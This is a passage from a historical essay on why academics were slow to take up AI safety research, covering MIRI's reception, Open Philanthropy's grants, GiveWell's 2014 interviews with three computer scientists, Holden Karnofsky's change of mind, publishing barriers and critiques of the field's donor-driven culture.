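The 3 percent figure is good evidence that few academics share the priorities of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, even after a decade of grants and publicity. It cannot show that concern has fallen since 2016, or that AI Impacts exaggerated it, because the questions differ. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, want more safety research, and still name misinformation as her greatest worry because it is already happening. The figure also doesn't measure how many respondents thought alignment was worth working on.

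### What reviewers made of MIRI's papers

A computer scientist who accepted Russell's argument in 2014 and wanted existing research to build on would have found little except papers from MIRI and FHI. Nobody surveyed academics about the quality of those papers. The closest substitute is Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment of MIRI, made while it was deciding whether to support the institute.

Its staff found the research unusually hard to judge because most of it did not belong to an established field. MIRI called its main programme "agent foundations". MIRI's researchers asked, for example, how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove, and how a program could trust a more powerful version of itself. They thought people would need to answer such questions before they could build a very capable system and be confident of what it would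 do.

Several technical advisers to Open Philanthropy read MIRI's papers from 2015 and 2016. Outside academics also reviewed three of the papers, and Open Philanthropy published their reviews anonymously. After considering their views, Open Philanthropy's staff concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its research programme had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research they could support. They likened the papers to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

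Open Philanthropy had just made AI risk a major priority, but it had a low opinion of MIRI's research, the best-known work on the subject. It nevertheless gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, because it credited the institute with recognising the alignment problem early and drawing attention to it, and because it thought its own judgment of the research might be wrong. It kept the grant well below what MIRI could have used because it wanted to show that it valued the institute without fully endorsing it.

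MIRI welcomed the grant but did not accept that its research was irrelevant. Its director, Nate Soares, had already defended the approach in 2015 with an example from chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess perfectly if it had unlimited time to examine every possible game. No computer could do this, but the description defined the problem, and later programmers worked out ways to approximate it. Soares argued that nobody could yet give a comparable description for alignment, and that if researchers would not know how to build a safe system even with unlimited computing power, more experience with real machines would not be enough.

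The reviewers had also missed what MIRI considered a major advance. Within days of the grant's announcement, the institute published a paper on "logical induction", a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and improving them over time. The method guarantees that a gambler can't win an unlimited amount by betting against its probabilities if he can lose only a limited amount and uses a strategy that a computer could carry out reasonably fast.

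This paper helped to change the position of Open Philanthropy, which in 2017 gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. An outstanding machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety had reviewed the work on logical induction very favourably, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with such strong credentials who was so enthusiastic about MIRI. Most of its advisers remained sceptical, but its staff now thought there was a better case that the research might be extremely valuable. They had also made several other grants in the area by then, so they worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach above all others.

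The annual grant rose to two and a half times its previous size, partly because of one reader. When a subject has so few experts, one opinion can sway a funding decision. Some of the technical advisers were also not neutral, because they favoured a rival approach of studying the safety of the neural networks that companies were already building.

Even so, the 2016 assessment is the best evidence for one version of the merit explanation, that academics objected to the work. The readers had time to assess MIRI's newer and more technical papers, and at least the advisers sympathised with its purpose. If they were unimpressed, a busy professor who looked at MIRI's earlier work in 2012 and put it aside was not necessarily protecting her career.

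It is much less clear how many professors had looked at the early work. Kruel asked some of his interviewees whether they knew the mathematical models of ideal agents that this kind of work drew on, and Plaisted replied that his own research did not relate to such questions. Professors who had not read the papers could not have rejected their contents, though they may have rejected the subject or distrusted an institute outside the universities. Selman recalled that the warnings came from outsiders and sounded alarmist, which suggests that some researchers dismissed them because of their source, without examining the work.

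### Did opinion change, or only behaviour?

Academics applied for the Future of Life Institute's grants in early 2015, but a year later most machine-learning researchers still thought the problem Stuart Russell had described was less valuable to work on than other problems. So a minority of researchers changed what they did before the profession as a whole saw the work as a priority. Support for safety research then grew, although belief in an intelligence explosion and the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe stayed almost the same. The greater support could be a result of the field's growth as easily as a cause of it, since people who work on a subject, or whose friends do, tend to think it important.

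Opinions from before the 2015 funding fit none of the explanations neatly. The 2009 panel and several of Kruel's interviewees rejected the idea of runaway machines, as we would expect if the merit explanation were right. But the panel thought research on reliable systems worthwhile, and some interviewees thought the larger problem real but distant. There is no sign that many academics considered the subject urgent and regretted that incentives kept them from working on it. However, nobody looked for such academics systematically, and any who feared for their reputations had reason to keep quiet.

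The most serious gap is the lack of a representative survey from before 2015 on the importance of AI safety. Someone could have written to a random sample of researchers with papers at a major machine-learning conference in 2013, shown them an argument like Russell's, and asked how important the problem was and whether they had thought about it before. It would have been just as useful to ask whether they had read any of the existing work, what they thought of it, and whether they would take up the subject if they had a grant. Surveying the same people again in 2018 would have shown which of them had changed their minds about the problem and which had started working on it without changing their minds.

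It is too late to conduct that survey now. AI safety has become a respectable subject with funding and jobs since 2013, and researchers who dismissed it then could easily believe they had always taken it seriously.

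## First-person accounts from funders and researchers

The best testimony about why academics stayed away comes from people who gave their reasons before there was any money, because memories of 2013 may have changed since. The little that survives includes GiveWell's published notes of its early 2014 interviews with the computer scientists Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. The three could not have known that Elon Musk would give $10 million a year later, though GiveWell, co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, advised donors. The notes are summaries, so they give the professors' reasons but not their exact words.

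### Three professors in early 2014

Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, had considered the question and given it a low priority. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he thought that computer viruses and privacy were more serious problems, and that advanced AI would probably not be a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. He also thought researchers had little reason to build a system that threatened society. He could imagine an accident in the very long run, and said his colleagues should consider the matter at least a little. His reasons fit the merit and ripeness explanations, and he did not mention grants or careers.

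GiveWell had introduced the subject to Mitchell by citing a section on ethics and risks in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. According to the book's website, as cited in TIME's *Stuart Russell*, 1,547 colleges and universities use it. Many professors therefore had at least a chance to consider the risks, although a lecturer short of time can easily skip a few pages on ethics.

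In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), Russell gives several reasons for his colleagues' lack of interest. People associated the danger with science fiction and with a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Some experts took warnings as an attack on their field by people who feared technology. Most were also busy with problems that mattered in the near future, and working on abstract risks would have taken time away from their current projects.

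But Russell thought the key obstacle was the lack of a technical framework. He proposed that about a dozen researchers go on a retreat for a week or two to devise one. They would then need a few years to publish it and get some useful results before they could expect money from government funders such as the NSF or DARPA. On this view, money was lacking mostly because the problem was ill-defined. Russell also thought the case for waiting had been stronger five or ten years earlier, before AI began to advance so quickly. He sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which hoped to attract funding for this kind of research. His account is more credible because he had some reason to tell a potential funder that money was the main problem, and he didn't.

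About a year later, nearly 300 teams applied to the Future of Life Institute's competition, before anyone had published an agreed framework. Most of the winners brought a framework from their own specialty, such as software verification or game theory. The lack of a common framework did not stop people from proposing projects, though it may have kept AI safety from becoming a single field.

Dietterich's account came closest to the explanation that incentives had held safety research back. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he said that AI researchers considered safety a legitimate object of study, but that funding agencies cared more about making systems more capable. He thought grants would probably increase academics' interest, although proposals might be hard to evaluate. No other academic is on record as predicting this so plainly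 before 2015.

There are two reasons to be careful with Dietterich's prediction that his field would respond well to grants. He was a professor talking to a possible funder, so he had an obvious interest in saying so. And most of the safety research he described was about robots, drones and systems that consult a person when a decision is difficult. He saw no evidence that machines were likely to improve themselves in a runaway chain reaction. He had worked on CALO, a DARPA project to build a digital assistant that learned from experience. The assistant could run for only about a week before it filled its disks.

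In 2015 Dietterich won $200,000 from FLI for work on systems that detect and explain anomalies. He had told GiveWell a year earlier that he was working on "competence modeling", which means giving machines a model of what they can and cannot do. The grant let him extend research he already valued.

Russell said that some people still considered AI safety less than serious, while Dietterich called it legitimate. Both were probably right, because Russell meant the loss of control over very advanced machines, which seems to have attracted most of the stigma, and Dietterich mostly meant reliability.

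### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky first heard about the alignment problem in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 essay *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls that he found the idea fascinating but felt unqualified to judge it. He therefore relied on other people's reactions, a form of modest epistemology. He assumed that an important subject would have experts, and that if they ignored an argument, they probably had a strong reply that they hadn't bothered to write down. For several years he considered the lack of impressive endorsements the most important fact about MIRI.

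MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, tried to answer Karnofsky in February 2011. Its staff told GiveWell (2011) that Jaan Tallinn, the Skype founder, had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal, had found nobody, and had become a donor. The search was short, and the story came from the charity that received his money. Karnofsky talked to Tallinn directly that year and was not persuaded.

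By then Karnofsky thought he might have found the experts' unstated objection, which concerned the difference between tools and agents. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, then leaves the decision to the driver. An agent would calculate the best route and start driving. Karnofsky argued that MIRI assumed advanced AI would be an agent, although nearly all existing software worked as a tool and tools would be much safer. His friends in technical jobs often found the idea intuitive, so he guessed that computer scientists ignored MIRI for a similar reason.

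Karnofsky (2012) made this argument, among many other criticisms, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He had read a very large share of MIRI's public writing and thought its case vague and poorly argued. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if MIRI built an agent that it and 100 expert reviewers believed to be safe. He also complained that MIRI published little, avoided testing its own abilities, and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, replied that the complaints were generally either correct or ones MIRI had not clearly answered in writing.

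In the same post, Karnofsky called reducing the risk of human extinction a fairly promising cause for philanthropists, although he rejected the best-known work on it.

He began to change his mind in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He came to believe that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's concerns, or avoided discussing them for fear of seeming unserious. He thought they did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the concerns. In June 2014, after GiveWell's interviews with the three professors, he wrote that his current guess was "lack of action despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now".

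Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared soon afterwards, and its reception changed Karnofsky's view more than anything before it. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, but clearer. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or condemn it. Instead, it attracted a lot of praise, and Russell agreed that there was an alignment problem. Karnofsky found no compelling objections in the criticism he read, and none of the AI researchers among the critics used his distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field gave him the impression that much of the book was new to their colleagues. The book's reception was a good test of his old theory, because anyone with a strong counterargument could now use it against a famous book.

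The Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 settled the matter for Karnofsky. He did not attend, but two people represented his organisation. Soon afterwards Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update", and cited the open letter as fairly clear evidence that many experts saw real risks worth studying. By 2016 Karnofsky was more cautious about the letter, which he thought was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, and he relied more on what he had heard about the conference.

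Karnofsky had been waiting for experts to assess the risks of advanced AI, but he concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise". The risks combined technical and social questions, did not correspond to any recognisable near-term problem, and did not belong to any branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about them than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

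He also came to think the argument itself was stronger, partly because of technology that had barely existed when he first heard it. He had learned about reinforcement learning, which seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its decisions, which weakened his hope that people could simply inspect a tool's reasoning.

### How much his account can show

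Most of what changed Karnofsky's mind happened before Musk announced his gift, and all of it before FLI paid its grantees. He noticed that many AI researchers had never encountered the arguments, which supports the inattention explanation, and that some were afraid of looking foolish. He did not infer from a rush of applicants that academics had been interested all along. He mentions Musk's money mainly because he feared that the subject might no longer need his help.

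The fear of looking foolish is an incentive, because a researcher's standing is at stake. Money would not obviously reduce that fear, and a grant from an unknown charity to study killer robots might even have made it worse. A signature from Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio would have helped more. If stigma was the main barrier, the open letter may have mattered as much as the grants that followed it.

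Karnofsky is a good witness in one respect, because he had publicly committed to the opposite view and changed it after an event turned out differently from what he expected. His June 2014 statement is especially useful because he wrote it before his organisation had spent anything on AI safety.

But his evidence about researchers was mostly second-hand. It came from friends describing their colleagues and from people who already took the subject seriously. Open Philanthropy reports many informal conversations with its scientific advisers Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who both went on to work on AI safety. His description also doesn't fit everyone GiveWell interviewed. Mitchell and Dietterich gave concrete reasons, whether or not they were good ones. Mitchell thought the danger was decades away, and Dietterich doubted that runaway improvement was likely.

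Karnofsky also had more at stake by the time he summarised the whole story for the public in September 2016, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016). His organisation had already made AI risk a major priority and backed a research centre at Berkeley, and he says his change of mind was a major factor in its decision to enter the field. A funder in this position would rather believe that experts had overlooked his new cause than that they had rejected it. To his credit, he adds that he is not certain he was right to change his mind, and that he still sympathises with people who hold his earlier views.

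Karnofsky concluded from the experience that in future he would demand less proof before deciding that a strange idea had failed because nobody engaged with it. One case is weak evidence for a general rule. To know whether the new rule is better, he would also have to count the strange ideas that experts ignored for good reason, and those rarely become anyone's major priority.

### What entrants said about themselves

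Russell's interest clearly predated the 2015 funding. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away with the impression that most AI researchers did not want to think about the long-term effects of success. According to *AI and Uncertainty*, the central idea of his later work came to him on the Paris Metro one winter evening in 2014. He was on sabbatical and was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the way to a choir rehearsal. He decided that designers should stop giving machines a fixed objective and instead build systems that work with people to realise complex, changing goals and preferences.

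GiveWell's notes from February 2014 confirm that Russell was already worried about how anyone could write down the right objective for a machine. That record is useful because people often improve a story like this as they retell it. FLI later helped to pay for *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the paper in which he, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expressed a similar idea mathematically. As a tenured professor with a sabbatical, Russell had time to think about an unfashionable problem, whereas a doctoral student with the same idea would have had to persuade a supervisor.

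By 2017, newcomers to AI safety had to give up less of an ordinary career. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei, by then at OpenAI, says the most valuable safety research also helps with present problems, and that people can do it the same way as any other machine learning. If he was right, a young researcher could work on safety while building an ordinary career. Amodei had an interest in saying this, since he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and wanted more researchers to work on such problems.

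None of these researchers reports having wanted to work on AI safety for years without being able to afford it. None says that money was the reason for taking it up either, but few people would admit that, and a professor who entered the field because a grant was available has good reason to say later that she had always cared about the subject. Researchers' own accounts are therefore much better at revealing interest that existed before the funding than interest the funding created, which makes it more striking that so few of them describe people held back by a lack of grants.

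### Why MIRI stayed outside the universities

Eliezer Yudkowsky blamed academic incentives, but he was explaining why his institute, MIRI, worked outside universities rather than why professors avoided AI safety. On a trip to Europe, several people asked him why MIRI thought it could do better than academia. He answered that funding from individual donors let MIRI avoid the pressure to publish constantly. He said that anyone who wants risky long-term research has to accept that the researchers will not be competitive in the best journals. His listeners seemed to think he was claiming that MIRI's staff were better than professors, but he meant only that the two groups had different incentives and that academics themselves complained about theirs.

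One reader who was sceptical of MIRI thought that Yudkowsky had misunderstood academics' complaints that universities discourage long-term projects. Academics who say this usually mean that conditions could be better, and they may still think that no other institution does such work as well. A scientist who applies for a grant must convince reviewers who know roughly as much as she does, whereas a charity only has to convince donors, who judge the work more superficially. The reader also thought that MIRI's small team had too little contact with other researchers and had agreed too early on a set of assumptions.

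A defender of MIRI replied by citing Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had written about the future of AI for many years. Hanson said nobody had funded any of his work on the future until Open Philanthropy did in 2016. This is good evidence that conventional funders neglected the subject. But Hanson wrote about it anyway on his university salary, and tenured computer scientists could have done the same.

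Karnofsky's criticisms from 2012 also count against Yudkowsky's account. MIRI was free from the pressure to publish, and it published little. Journals and grant panels may push researchers towards professionally safe topics, but they also make researchers explain their work to people who do not already agree with them.

### Barriers that money did not remove

Some academics still have trouble publishing on AI risk even though grants have become plentiful, which suggests that a lack of grants was not the only obstacle. The economist Jakub Growiec wrote a paper with Klaus Prettner on economic growth and the risk that transformative AI causes human extinction. In *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare* (2025), Growiec reports that conference and seminar audiences received the paper well, but journal editors rejected it seven times without sending it to reviewers. *Futures*,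 a journal for the study of the future, told him the topic was outside its scope.

When an editor finally sent the paper out for review, the reviewers recommended rejection. One objected that the probabilities of extinction were subjective and had no empirical support. Growiec replies that nobody can collect data on past extinctions caused by AI. He adds that the argument does not depend on any particular number, since in most circumstances even a very small chance of extinction would justify more spending to reduce it. The reviewer also wanted practical ways to achieve alignment, but Growiec points out that nobody has solved alignment yet.

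He offers two explanations. The first is that journals prefer empirical studies, although data about AI are out of date almost as soon as anyone collects them. The second is his guess that the idea of extinction frightens editors. In a separate online comment, Growiec gives the simpler reason that reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and editors avoid risk, so a small change to an established theory is much easier to publish. If this is the problem, economists with unusual theories about trade or taxation would face it too.

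Whether Growiec's seven rejections without review show prejudice depends on how often editors reject other papers this way. Assuming for illustration that each editor decides independently, an average paper would be rejected seven times in a row less than 1 percent of the time if editors turn away half of all submissions (0.5 to the seventh power). If they turn away 80 percent, it would happen to about one paper in five. Growiec's post is a complaint about his own rejections, and authors whose papers do well rarely write such posts. One researcher replied that, after many rejections, about ten papers on transformative AI had got through peer review, and that papers on surviving a nuclear winter were even harder to publish.

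Growiec was interested in the subject without being paid to be, and he did the work before he knew whether it would be rewarded. His experience is good evidence that a researcher can lack publications even when money is available. However, the reviewers described their objections as scientific. If an editor sincerely thinks that guesses about extinction are bad science, that is a judgment of merit, but it also gives every economist who hears about it an incentive to choose another topic. The incentives and merit explanations can therefore both be true of the same profession. Growiec also notes that the Stanford economist Chad Jones published a warning about existential risk in a leading journal, and credits Jones's reputation. Evidently, a famous author can write about a topic that would harm a less famous one.

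In computer science, the stigma has faded, but it lasted much longer than the shortage of grants. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their attitude to suspicion of someone recruiting for a religion. Both spoke in late 2025, ten years after the first FLI grants. Krueger works on AI safety and might exaggerate the hostility he has faced, but Saphra has less reason to. If they are right, funding drew some academics into the subject but did not make it respectable to the rest.

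Some of this suspicion was a response to how people in the field behaved. Many alignment researchers publish first on the LessWrong forum, which also carries posts on transhumanism and what Transformer calls techno-eugenics. Krueger has written that some established academics see unsupported claims on the forum and conclude that its users are ignorant and overconfident. A professor who avoids alignment for this reason may be protecting her reputation, or she may just think poorly of what she has read there.

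Safety researchers outside universities have also chosen to avoid academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons he usually heard from such researchers: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. Only the last resembles an objection to peer review itself. The other two suggest that the group had stopped trying to reach outsiders, which would have made it harder for an interested professor to find the work or take it seriously.

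Low pay and limited equipment now keep some people out of universities. The average doctoral student in computer science earns roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, and Krueger says many researchers believe they have to join a company to work on the best models. Because these problems affect anyone who studies large AI systems, it is hard to interpret recent departures from academia as a loss of interest in safety.

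### Donors and the culture of the field

Critics think the money created a new barrier by tying AI safety to a small community with its own beliefs. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that people drawn to effective altruism and existential risk have formed a community in which recruitment and research reinforce each other. Donors fund programmes that bring in newcomers, who learn which problems the community considers important and then make those problems look more established by working on them. If this is accurate, some of the growth since 2015 has been in a group that selects people who agree with it.

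Ahmed and colleagues describe this pattern but cannot show what the same people would have worked on without the donors. Scientific fields commonly recruit students through courses and prizes and teach them which questions matter. AI safety is unusual because a few people provide so much of its money. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. Its staff, its grantees and AI company employees often know one another, and some are friends, housemates or couples. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these conflicts of interest in good faith.

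The most direct accusation comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who in 2021 criticised the methods of research on existential risk. Cremer wrote that many people in the community read the draft carefully and improved it, but that others tried to stop her and Kemp from publishing it, largely for fear of offending important funders. Cremer and Kemp had an obvious grievance, and the people they accused may have had other objections to the paper. But researchers who fear losing grants have good reason to keep quiet, so few such complaints would probably become public even if the problem were common.

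Funders may also influence which topics academics choose. Saphra and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some professors had taken up mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers, because students needed advisers and funders needed people to give grants to. They joked, "There is free pizza," which describes interest attracted by money better than the entrants' own accounts do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the recent enthusiasm for this research misguided and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. He runs an organisation with a different research programme, so he is not a neutral judge of which topics deserve funding.

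These criticisms apply more to the non-profits and training programmes that depend on a few donors than to universities, since only about one in six of the safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences in 2026 had a visible connection to an organisation or funder with a special interest in safety. But a closed culture can also affect academics who never take money from those donors. A professor who thinks alignment is important but dislikes the people most associated with it may avoid the field, or do similar research under another name.
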